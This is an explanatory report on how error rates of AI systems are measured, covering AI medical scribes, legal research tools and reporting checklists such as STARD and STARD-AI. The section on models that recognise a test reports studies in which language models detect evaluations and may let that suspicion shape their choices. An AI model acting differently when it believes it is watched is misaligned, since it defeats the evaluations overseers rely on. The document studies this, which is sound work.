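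Complaints about a transcription service have the same weakness. A hundred complaints could come from a thousand transcripts or from ten million, and a company that makes complaining easier will receive more of them.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, could calculate a crash rate because it knew how far its cars had travelled. Its researchers compared crashes over 7.14 million miles without a human driver with estimates for human drivers. But Lin and colleagues note that the organisation with the most complete data often has an interest in the result. They recommend that operators disclose their definitions and methods, and that outsiders repeat the analysis where possible. AI companies are in the same position, since only they can draw a random sample of their customers' conversations.

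### What past traffic leaves out

Privacy rules limit which real cases an evaluator can see. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and automatically removed identifying information first. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. A hospital that uses one of these products can't assume that the rates for ChatGPT apply.

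When people download a model and run it themselves, as many do with Whisper, the developer has no traffic to sample and would have to recruit users who agree to share recordings. WildChat used a similar approach for chatbots. This public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 came from users who received free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats.

When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of three newer models, their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. The forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence, but anybody can collect it for any company's models. A public archive of ordinary recordings, with pauses and background noise, would let outsiders do the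 same for speech recognisers.

Past traffic also reflects what people trusted the old system to do. If a dictation program is unreliable, doctors may use it only for short notes and read every word. Once it improves, they may leave it running for a whole consultation and stop checking. The recordings would then contain more silence and doctors would catch fewer errors, so patients could face more uncorrected fabrications even though the model is better. Testing the new model on recordings of the old, short notes would not reveal this.

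New features cause a similar problem, because nobody has used them yet. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well replay would work after a sudden expansion in what a model can do. Very rare failures are also hard to detect, since an error that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, as in the hospital example above.

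### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a blood sample, a language model might behave differently because it is part of a study. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 99% to 100% of conversations from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

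This is a strong argument for replay, though a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In one group of tests for deceptive behaviour, GPT-5.2 mentioned 26.8% of the time in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of the time in real conversations.

The rate can be much higher for newer models. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a version of it through alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In one of these, the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that behaves well under those conditions may not behave well when it believes the situation is real.

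Anthropic has looked for signs that this suspicion affects what the model does. In 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, and 36% of those of Claude Opus 5.5, a judge concluded from the model's internal signals that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

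These findings concern conduct, such as whether a model breaks rules or deceives its users, and may not apply to fabrication. A model that follows rules because it detects signs of a test can't gain missing knowledge the same way, but it could take more care, for example by checking sources or admitting uncertainty more often. An evaluator could test for this effect by asking the same factual questions in the style of an exam and in ordinary conversation, then comparing the fabrication rates.

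## Medical note-taking and legal research tools

An AI scribe transcribes a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Some scribes, such as Nabla's, have used a version of Whisper for the transcript. A legal research tool answers a lawyer's question and cites cases and statutes for its answer. Companies sell both to experts who want to save time, and outsiders have found many more errors in both than the companies' claims suggested.

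### Ontario's approved scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, has a list of approved scribes that took effect in April 2025. To test accuracy, it sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran their own software on the recordings and sent back the notes, and clinicians from two provincial health bodies graded them. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) counts the problems that the graders noted for the 20 vendors who won approval:

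| Problem in the notes | Vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one test | 17 |
| Named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Contained fabrications | 9 |
| Missed mental health issues, or key details about them, in both tests | 6 |

Every vendor had at least one of these problems. Some notes proposed blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Others included "no masses found", although nobody discussed masses in the recordings. A doctor who read that later could assume that somebody had checked for masses.

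Accuracy hardly affected which vendors won approval. It was worth 20 of the 530 points (4%), while a presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). Vendors needed 371 points overall, with no minimum for accuracy, so one that scored zero on accuracy could still have passed easily. The auditors recommended giving accuracy, security and bias more weight. Supply Ontario disagreed with that recommendation but said it would set minimum scores in future.

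### What two consultations can show

These figures are counts of vendors, not notes, so "12 of 20" doesn't mean that 60% of notes named the wrong drug. If errors are independent across notes, a product that fabricates in one note in ten has an 81% chance (0.9²) of passing both tests. Supply Ontario would have needed to test such a product on 29 consultations to have a 95% chance of catching a fabrication.

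The same reasoning gives a rough rate per note. Nine of 20 vendors, or 45%, fabricated at least once. If the products were all alike and each fabricated in a share p of its notes, then

1 − (1 − p)² = 0.45, so p = 1 − √0.55 ≈ 26%

With only 20 products, the range compatible with chance is about 14% to 42%. The auditors counted a vendor once whether it fabricated in one note or both, so the share of the 40 notes with fabrications was between 22.5% and 45%.

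The test also can't distinguish good products from ones that passed by chance. If all 20 products fabricated information in 26% of notes, about 11 would still be expected to pass both tests, and 11 did.

These results don't establish the error rate in real use. The 40 notes came from only two conversations, so a single confusing passage could have caused errors by many of the products. Real consultations vary in length, background noise, accents and the number of drugs discussed, and two recordings can't represent that variation.

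The vendors also made their notes offline. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but the auditors point out that the vendors could have processed each recording several times. If a vendor with a 26% fabrication rate ran each recording twice and always sent the better note, its measured rate would fall to about 7%. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, doctors who use scribes argue that the agency's reliance on unverified vendor information was a more important finding than the fabrications.

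### Newer products and stricter counting

The tested software was more than a year old when the audit appeared in May 2026, so its results may not describe the versions that doctors now use. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, offer more recent evidence. They ran three commercial scribes, which they don't name, on 142 consultations in June and August 2026. The consultations included 57 recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 American encounters and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. (Fox writes from a company, Composo, but the study tests none of the authors' own products.)

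The researchers used an AI model to search the 565 notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each important one, and a third settled disagreements. After this review, 177 notes (31.3%) still had at least one error that had not been rejected. A physician on the research team checked 21 of the remaining errors and confirmed 20, and an outside clinician confirmed all 12 in a separate sample.

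Many of the errors were fabrications. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the name of a cancer drug. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, another scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold a treatment for heart attacks. Two scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Access to patient records, which the scribes lacked, might have prevented some of the invented names and dates. Excluding errors about identity and dates, the rate was 24.8%.

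The mix of consultations affected the error rate here too. Errors appeared in 43.4% of notes from the British recordings and 28.3% of notes from the American ones. The rate was only 18.3% for the 30 scenarios in which the researchers had planted traps, so these were not the hardest cases.

The standard for counting an error mattered even more. Fox and colleagues reviewed the candidate errors in 115 of the notes in several ways:

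| Reviewer and instruction | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to reject any error it could reasonably dispute | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, with the same instruction | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to keep anything a reasonable reader would want corrected | 96.5% |

A vendor could honestly publish any of these figures. The strict count may be too low, because the two clinicians also saw 13 candidates that the models had rejected, and they judged all 13 to be real errors. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with whatever someone had flagged.

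Earlier studies, which Fox and colleagues summarise, used still other standards. Palm, Bergman and Asgari each led a study with ties to a company that sells AI scribes. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to review their own AI-drafted notes in a real clinic.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Palm and colleagues | Notes with a "hallucination", by a single yes-or-no question | 31% of AI notes, 20% of physicians' notes |
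| Bergman and colleagues | AI notes with an error | 24.4% by automated review, 6.2% by clinicians without assistance |
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes with an accidental omission | 18% of 356 notes |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences with a "hallucination" | 1.47% of 12,999 sentences |

Some of these results are closer than they look. If 1.47% of sentences contain a fabrication and errors are independent, a 25-sentence note has a 31% chance of containing at least one. The note length is only an illustration, but a company could report either "1.5%" or "31%" for the same product.

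People's notes contain errors too, as Palm and colleagues' figure for physicians shows. If an AI scribe with a 31% error rate replaces notes with a 20% rate, the error rate rises by 11 percentage points. Reddy and colleagues compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standardised cases, and blinded raters scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality they assessed. Neither comparison measures which notes lead to more harm.

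### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Supporters of scribes reply that a doctor reads the draft before it enters the record. A communiqué from the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, calls the inaccuracies in the Ontario audit a manageable risk if procurement is disciplined and humans review the notes. Regulators rely on the same safeguard. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation doesn't count as a medical device because, as Fox and colleagues explain, the summary is for a clinician to review. In Ontario, official guidelines told doctors to check the notes, but the approved products didn't have to make them confirm that they had.

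Bergman and colleagues' two figures give some idea of how much a reader might miss. If the automated reviewer was always right, unassisted clinicians overlooked about three quarters of the notes with errors. If it raised many false alarms, they overlooked fewer. Clinicians in a study may also read more carefully than a doctor at the end of a long day.

Doctors notice some of the errors that AI scribes make. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used scribes. Of these users, 32% said that errors occurred often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. The survey can't show what share of errors doctors catch, because they could report only the ones they noticed.

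Patients have found errors that their doctors missed. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026) draws on 44 stories that people chose to submit and a poll of 4,039 adults. One patient, a health professional, spotted a false diagnosis in a summary. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes other cases from Healthwatch. A test result of "null demyelination" lost the word "null", so the patient's record showed nerve damage. Another record included advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

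These stories prove that some errors get past clinicians, but like other complaints, they can't show how often this happens, and they leave out patients who never read their records. In the poll, nearly 90% of people with a recent appointment were unaware of a scribe being used, although many of their doctors may not have used one. Healthwatch England says it is still unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes.

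Even careful review would let some errors through. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day and 31% of the draft notes contain an error, as in the tests by Fox and colleagues, about six notes a day would be faulty. The doctor would still sign about one faulty note a day after correcting 80% of them, and nearly five after correcting a quarter.

Participants at a workshop held by the British medicines regulator warned that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable, which could cancel out the gains from better software. For example, if the share of faulty drafts fell from 30% to 15% but doctors missed 50% of them instead of 20%, the share of signed notes with errors would rise from 6% to 7.5%.

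Omissions are particularly hard to catch because the reader has to remember what is missing. Software so far helps only a little. In tests by Fox and colleagues, ordinary AI judges did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes with a missing fact from complete notes. A specially developed prompt flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete notes.

### Satisfaction is easier to measure than safety

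*AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review which found that health systems measured users' satisfaction with AI scribes but neglected patient safety. The same is true of one of the largest trials, in which Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to one of two scribes or to neither. They measured the doctors' experience over 48,349 visits with a scribe, but learned about errors from a survey rather than by checking the notes.

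Doctors' satisfaction with a tool is a poor substitute for its error rate, because they can be satisfied with a tool that often makes errors. In the survey of British doctors, 80% of scribe users said they spent less time on documentation and 55% rated the notes as better than standard ones, even though a third often saw errors. A doctor can reasonably prefer a tool that saves an hour and needs some corrections, but that preference doesn't measure the errors that nobody corrected.

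### Legal research tools

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, has made a similar argument for its AI research tool. In Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the company says customers gave extremely positive feedback even when they found inaccuracies. It was responding to researchers at Stanford and Yale, who had tested tools whose makers promised a great deal.

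LexisNexis, the main competitor of Thomson Reuters, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that his or her company's method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Both companies used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that neither company had published evidence for its claims.

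The companies also used the word "hallucination" in different ways. LexisNexis's promise is true in a narrow sense if every link leads to a real document, even one that doesn't support the answer. When the researchers asked LexisNexis's tool about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, the tool cited a real case by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues therefore counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. This definition goes beyond fabrication to include relying on a real case that a higher court has overruled.

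The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they couldn't pick questions the tools were known to fail. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 asked for simple facts about cases and 22 contained a false assumption. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who couldn't see the first grades, marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the first grade on 85.4% of them.

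| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

"Incomplete" covers refusals and correct answers without a citation. Of its other answers, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about 46%, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. It looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column because those percentages are shares of all responses, including incomplete ones.

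Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words with the same chance of error per word, its error rate would have been roughly 26%, so length could explain about half of the gap between the two tools' rates.

### The dispute over the product and the method

Magesh and colleagues first published results for only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. LexisNexis promoted the comparison in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which emphasised that its tool gave accurate answers more than three times as often as its competitor's.

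Thomson Reuters objected that *AI on Trial* had tested the wrong product. The company had designed Ask Practical Law AI to search its own practical guides and to decline questions they didn't cover. The objection is reasonable, just as a medical test should be judged on the patients it is meant for. The tool's design explains many of its incomplete answers, but not its false ones. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which it considered the right one for the study, and that tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

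The company then disputed the method. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024), the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the types of question that customers ask, and it considered how helpful the answers were and how much harm an inaccuracy might do. The Stanford figure was 42%. Counting every incomplete answer as accurate would raise that only to 67%, so the remaining 23 points must come from different questions, more lenient grading or changes to the product. Outsiders would need the company's questions and grades to tell which.

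Giving more weight to everyday questions in the Stanford set probably wouldn't close the gap, because the tools were most accurate on questions with a false assumption and less accurate on the types lawyers ask most. But all the questions were meant to be challenging, and a lawyer's routine queries may be easier.

Magesh and colleagues wanted to find out whether the problem had been solved, as the advertising implied. They say they weren't estimating the error rate in ordinary use, because only the companies know what their customers ask. A set of hard questions suits their purpose, since a few dozen false answers are enough to refute a claim that errors have almost disappeared. But the same test can't establish that a law firm will see errors in 17% or 33% of its answers.

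### Later legal tests

In October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI published a test of three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and a group of lawyers who worked without AI. The test, described in *VLAIR* (2025), used 200 questions of types common in private practice. Accuracy made up half of the total score, and an answer counted as accurate only if it had no incorrect elements.

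LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four AI products scored within four points of one another. With 200 questions, chance could easily produce differences that small. In a press release on Business Wire, Alexi reports that it was 80% accurate, compared with 71% for the lawyers. As with medical notes, the human score makes the AI score easier to interpret, because it shows that a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time may still be more accurate than a lawyer working alone.

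The test can't show whether the products in the Stanford study have improved, because neither Westlaw's nor LexisNexis's tool was in it. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. At least one major vendor took part but then didn't want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results will tend to be better than those of the market as a whole.

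### The two markets side by side

| | Medical scribes in Ontario | Legal research tools |
|---|---|---|
| What vendors claimed | That their products met requirements such as comprehensive notes | Citations free of hallucinations, or about 90% accuracy |
| Test cases | Two simulated consultations | 202 challenging questions |
| Who ran the software | The vendors, offline | The researchers |
| What the headline figure counts | Vendors with at least one error of a given kind | Answers with a false statement or an unsupportive citation |
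| Who judged the output | Clinicians chosen by the buyer's side | Researchers with legal expertise |
| Who checks it in use | The doctor who signs the note | The lawyer who relies on the answer |

The legal study is the stronger test because it had many more cases, fixed the questions in advance and gave vendors no chance to choose their best output. The Ontario test used the same recordings for every product, which was fair in principle, but two recordings were too few for the comparison to mean much.

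In both markets, a vendor's figure of about 90% depended on what the vendor counted as an error. Thomson Reuters took helpfulness and potential harm into account. One scribe company reported that its product captured 90.2% of the relevant details, but Fox and colleagues found that the company had counted a missing detail only if the omission was major or critical. Not counting trivial errors can be sensible, as long as buyers can see the rule.

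A lawyer can open a cited case to see whether it supports the tool's answer, although reading every source uses up much of the time the tool saved. A doctor who doubts a sentence in an AI-written note can compare it with the recording of the visit if the clinic kept one, but otherwise has to rely on memory.

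## STARD and other reporting standards

A buyer can compare the error rates of two AI scribes only if both vendors report what they counted, which recordings they used and who checked the notes. Since 2003, medical researchers have had a checklist for reporting this kind of information, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies (STARD).

### How researchers wrote STARD

Reviewers who examined studies of medical tests published in four major medical journals from 1978 to 1993 found the methods mediocre at best. Many reports left out so much that the reviewers couldn't assess them fully. In 1999, a working group of Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, met in Rome and decided to work on improving reporting first.

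Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2003) describe the STARD checklist in *Towards complete and accurate reporting of studies of diagnostic accuracy*. They found 33 existing checklists and assembled a list of 75 possible items. In September 2000, researchers, journal editors and professional organisations spent two days cutting the list to 25. Where possible, they kept items with evidence of an effect on a test's measured accuracy, though for several items the evidence was limited.

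In the 2015 revision, which has 30 items, Bossuyt and colleagues added items on the study's hypotheses, planned size, registration in a public database and sources of funding. Without a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, such as "sensitivity is above 95%", researchers can present almost any result as a success. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) explains every item and cites a survey in which 88% of 126 reports from leading journals stated no clear hypothesis.

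The 2003 list had two items on reproducibility, meaning whether a test gives the same result when repeated, but the 2015 revision has no separate item for it. This matters for AI systems such as Whisper, whose output can change from one run to the next.

### What a STARD report contains

Researchers begin with the test's intended use and its place among existing tests. As Cohen and colleagues explain, a cheap test that doctors use to rule out a disease needs very high sensitivity, while a test that confirms a disease needs very high specificity. The same sensitivity and specificity can therefore be good for one purpose and useless for another.

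The report then covers who could take part, and where, when and how the researchers found them. One item is "Whether participants formed a consecutive, random, or convenience series". In an example from Cohen and colleagues, children with sore throats entered a study only when its first author was in the emergency department. This sample may not represent the children who came at other times. A benchmark maker could likewise describe where the recordings came from and who selected them.

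Researchers have to describe both the index test and the reference standard "in sufficient detail to allow replication". For a blood test, this includes how the laboratory prepared the sample, which equipment it used and what it calculated afterwards. For a speech recogniser, it would include how they cut the audio, which model and settings they used, and which filters they used to remove text at the end. If the test has a threshold, they also have to say whether they chose it before or after seeing the results. Choosing the best-performing threshold afterwards tends to make a test look better than it is, especially in a small study.

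Another item covers blinding, meaning what the people who read the test or applied the reference standard already knew. Two more cover missing data and "How indeterminate index test or reference standard results were handled". For some tests, up to 40% of results are indeterminate. Cohen and colleagues describe a best-case calculation, which counts all such results as correct, and a worst-case calculation, which counts them all as wrong. Suppose a system produces usable transcripts for 900 of 1,000 clips, and nine of those transcripts contain an error. The error rate across all clips is 0.9% in the best case and 10.9% in the worst. Reporting only that 1% of usable transcripts contain an error leaves out the other 100 clips.

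A flow diagram shows how many people were eligible, how many dropped out and why, and how many received each test. Of the 360 patients assessed in one bowel cancer study, 229 completed it. The diagram also shows how many people with each test result never had the reference standard, so readers can use it to spot verification bias.

Researchers also report how severe the disease was in patients who had it, and how common each alternative diagnosis was in those who did not. Cohen and colleagues give the example of exercise tests for heart disease, which detected 39% of cases with one diseased artery, 58% with two and 77% with three. A study that enrolled only patients with three diseased arteries could therefore report nearly twice the sensitivity of a study that enrolled only patients with one.

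The results include a table of counts. One study asked 64 patients with suspected appendicitis whether driving over speed bumps had hurt:

| | Appendicitis | No appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| Pain over speed bumps | 33 | 21 |
| No pain | 1 | 9 |

Sensitivity is 33 of 34, or 97%, and specificity is 9 of 30, or 30%. Readers need the counts to calculate the 95% confidence intervals (about 85% to 100% for sensitivity and 15% to 49% for specificity) and to check the percentages for arithmetical mistakes, which Cohen and colleagues say are not rare.

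Researchers then report any analyses of how accuracy varies between groups and state which ones they planned in advance. In the discussion, they consider the likely direction of any bias and what the results mean for the intended use.

STARD's item on adverse events suits software badly because it covers harm from carrying out the test, such as a bowel perforation during an endoscopy. Running a speech recogniser on a recording doesn't injure anyone, so a developer could truthfully report no adverse events even if an invented diagnosis in the transcript led to the wrong treatment. An AI version would need to cover harm from acting on the output.

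### Reporting, judging and deciding what to measure

A study can satisfy every STARD item and still be poor. If a company tests a speech recogniser on 25 recordings that its own engineers picked, and says so, its report is complete but the result is weak evidence. Cohen and colleagues write that the item on blinding is meant to give readers the information they need to interpret the findings, not to call blinding desirable or undesirable.

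Reviewers use a different tool, QUADAS-2, to judge whether a study's methods could have distorted its results. They separately rate the risk of bias in patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. For the first three, they also rate how well the study fits their review question. *Cancer Risk Prediction Using Machine Learning for Supporting Early Cancer Diagnosis* applies QUADAS-AI, a version for AI, to 34 studies. It rates 94.1% of them at high risk of bias for the index test, typically because the researchers had not tested the model on external data. But it rates 82.4% at low risk for flow and timing, a difference that a total score would have hidden.

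*Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes two newer versions of QUADAS. Reviewers use QUADAS-3 to judge individual accuracy estimates instead of whole studies, and QUADAS-C to judge comparisons, such as one model against another or a model against a clinician. QUADAS-C would suit the comparison of Whisper with rival services on clips where Whisper had failed, because a comparison can be biased even when the test of each system is sound.

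Neither STARD nor QUADAS requires anyone to run a particular test, so a company can comply with a reporting standard by accurately describing a narrow test. A regulator, a large buyer or somebody else with authority would have to set rules on measurement, such as requiring developers to test every speech recogniser on 3,000 clips without speech.

### STARD-AI and the TRIPOD checklists

Researchers who test AI systems soon found gaps in STARD. Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues (2021) list several in *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*. One is that "validation" has no fixed meaning. Many engineers use a validation set to tune a model during development, but doctors usually take "validation" to mean testing the finished product. A report that a model "achieved 95% in validation" could therefore describe either. Other gaps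 concern how researchers prepare the data, how they divide it for training and testing, and their use of scores that few doctors know.

To choose new items, the group surveyed 80 experts, who gave more than 2,500 responses, and held discussions with patients. Experts then rated each candidate item. Items that at least 75% of them rated important or very important went forward to a final meeting.

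Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025) present the finished checklist in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It adds 18 new or modified items to those from STARD 2015, and more than 240 people took part in developing it. The additions cover the datasets, the AI system and how researchers evaluated it, and whether it is biased against some groups of people. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, they include where the data came from, how it was labelled and whether the researchers tested the system on outside data. With these details, a reader could recognise the X-ray collections whose labels came from a program that misread doctors' reports.

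In 2021 the group expected to release the checklist in the third quarter of that year, but it came out in 2025, three years after Whisper. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* notes that AI may change faster than the checklist, and that the checklist's length could put researchers off.

STARD-AI is also meant for systems that detect or classify something, such as a tumour on a scan. An AI scribe writes text, so a researcher using STARD-AI would first have to define a yes-or-no question, such as whether a note contains a fabrication. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 checklist for health studies of language models, fits scribes better because it has items for particular tasks, including summarising text. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, covers models that predict a patient's condition or future health, such as the Epic sepsis model.

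### Whether researchers follow the checklists

More than 200 medical journals recommend or require STARD. In *Reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (2015), Korevaar and Cohen, who belong to the group behind STARD, examined its effect over ten years. They combined six comparisons of studies from before and after 2003 and found that the later studies reported an average of 1.4 more of the 25 items. In 12 leading journals, the average rose from 11.9 items in 2000 to 13.6 in 2004 and 15.3 in 2012. Korevaar and Cohen had expected a larger improvement, since all but one of the 12 journals endorsed STARD. These comparisons had no control group of journals that STARD could not have influenced, so reporting may also have improved for other reasons.

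Two studies of radiology journals help to show whether requiring STARD works better than recommending it. *European Radiology* began recommending STARD in mid-2017. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy*, found that the average number of STARD items reported rose from 15.1 in 2015 to 16.3 in 2019, out of the 29 they could score. *Radiology* had long endorsed STARD and made it compulsory in 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use*, found a gain of 2.2 items in that journal over the same years.

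With 114 studies from one journal and 66 from the other, the difference between gains of 1.2 and 2.2 items could easily be due to chance. The raters also knew which year each study came from. The results for single items are more informative:

| Share of studies reporting the item | *Radiology*, 2015 | *Radiology*, 2019 | *European Radiology*, 2015 | *European Radiology*, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
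| Consecutive, random or convenience series | 56% | 93% | 45% | 54% |
| Flow diagram | 38% | 96% | 21% | 50% |
| Index test in enough detail to repeat | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Reference standard in enough detail to repeat | 62% | 63% | 45% | 44% |
| What assessors of the reference standard knew | 26% | 37% | 21% | 26% |
| Handling of indeterminate results | 28% | 22% | 17% | 6% |
| Handling of missing data | 31% | 22% | 29% | 25% |
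| Table of counts | 5% | 11% | 10% | 19% |

Authors at *Radiology* got better at including the flow diagram and naming the type of sample, but not at explaining how they had handled unclear or missing results, even though editors required the STARD checklist. Some may have had no such results and seen no need to mention it. But readers can't distinguish their reports from those whose authors counted every result or left out the problem cases without saying so.

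Authors can also report many items without having the checklist in mind. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* covers 74 studies of bedside ultrasound, which reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Only five cited STARD.

Studies of AI have similar gaps. In *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022) scored 51 abstracts from two 2019 conferences against a short version of STARD for abstracts. On average, the abstracts reported 5.8 of the 11 items. Only eight gave a margin of error, eight described the type of sample, and none gave a registration number. Neither conference had adopted the checklist, so these figures describe what researchers report without it.

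The abstracts used 30 performance measures and gave sample sizes in patients, biopsies, slides or small image patches. One reported 55,000 patches from 50 cases. For judging accuracy in new patients, that is much closer to a sample of 50 than to one of 55,000.

Later reviews of full AI studies found similar omissions. *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation* scored 13 studies of lung disease against TRIPOD+AI and found that they covered 54.3% of it on average, but only 43.3% of the part on results. Only two of the nine studies in *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* had registered a protocol. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* checked trials against CONSORT-AI, a checklist for randomised trials of AI. Nearly all the reports stated the intended use, but only 36.5% analysed the system's errors, and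 none described how the researchers had dealt with poor-quality input, which for a speech recogniser would include noise and silence.

### Whether better reporting changes decisions

These evaluations counted items in published papers. They didn't check whether complete reports led doctors or hospitals to choose better tests, so they can't show that patients benefited. Both studies of radiology journals compared each paper's STARD score with how often other researchers cited it and found no clear relationship. Citations only roughly indicate influence, but the result gives no reason to think that readers seek out well-reported studies.

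Complete reports have a clearer benefit for people who review many studies at once. Reviewers found that studies with separate control groups exaggerated a test's odds ratio threefold, and they could find this only because enough authors had described how they chose their patients. Reviewers can ask authors for missing details, but this is slow, and authors may no longer have them.

A good report also can't influence a buyer who gives accuracy little weight, as Ontario's procurement agency did when it chose AI scribes. Even if every vendor had supplied a flawless STARD report, the agency might have approved much the same products.

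### What AI developers report

AI developers have their own reporting document, the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It covers the model's version, intended and unsuitable uses, training and test data, and performance. Mitchell and her colleagues wanted separate results for different groups of people and conditions, with confidence intervals where possible. Many published cards contain much less. Whisper's card, for example, includes a warning about invented text but not how often it occurs.

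Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish long system cards with their main models, covering safety tests and safeguards as well as performance. The cards follow no common template, so a company can change its tests from one release to the next or leave out basic details. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate but not the number of test items used to calculate it, a number that any STARD report would include.

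Raman and colleagues propose documenting the benchmark instead of the model. The makers of a benchmark fill in a BenchmarkCard once, and anyone who wants to rely on the scores then notes which of its assumptions hold in their own setting. Their example is the benchmark version of the trial in which people used a language model to identify a medical condition:

| Question on the card | The benchmark | Use by patients |
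|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Experienced doctors | Patients write their own messages |
| Do they contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Patients may leave things out or get them wrong |
| Is there one message or a conversation? | One message | A conversation |
| Who makes the final decision? | The model | The patient |
| What counts as success? | The model's answer is correct | Depends on whether the patient acts on the answer |

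A hospital could fill in the last column in an afternoon and see that it can conclude little about its patients from a score of 95%. In *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), Raman and colleagues recommend testing the doubtful assumptions next, one at a time. Developers can check assumptions about messages and conversations by collecting real messages and conversations, but they need an experiment with users to check assumptions about what people do with the answers.

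The question about success matters even when users like a system. Raman and colleagues cite a study in which health workers viewed notes written with a language model's help more favourably, but did not get better at deciding which patients needed tests. The card in their example doesn't ask about sample size, margins of error or who checked the answers, so it would add to a STARD report rather than replace it.

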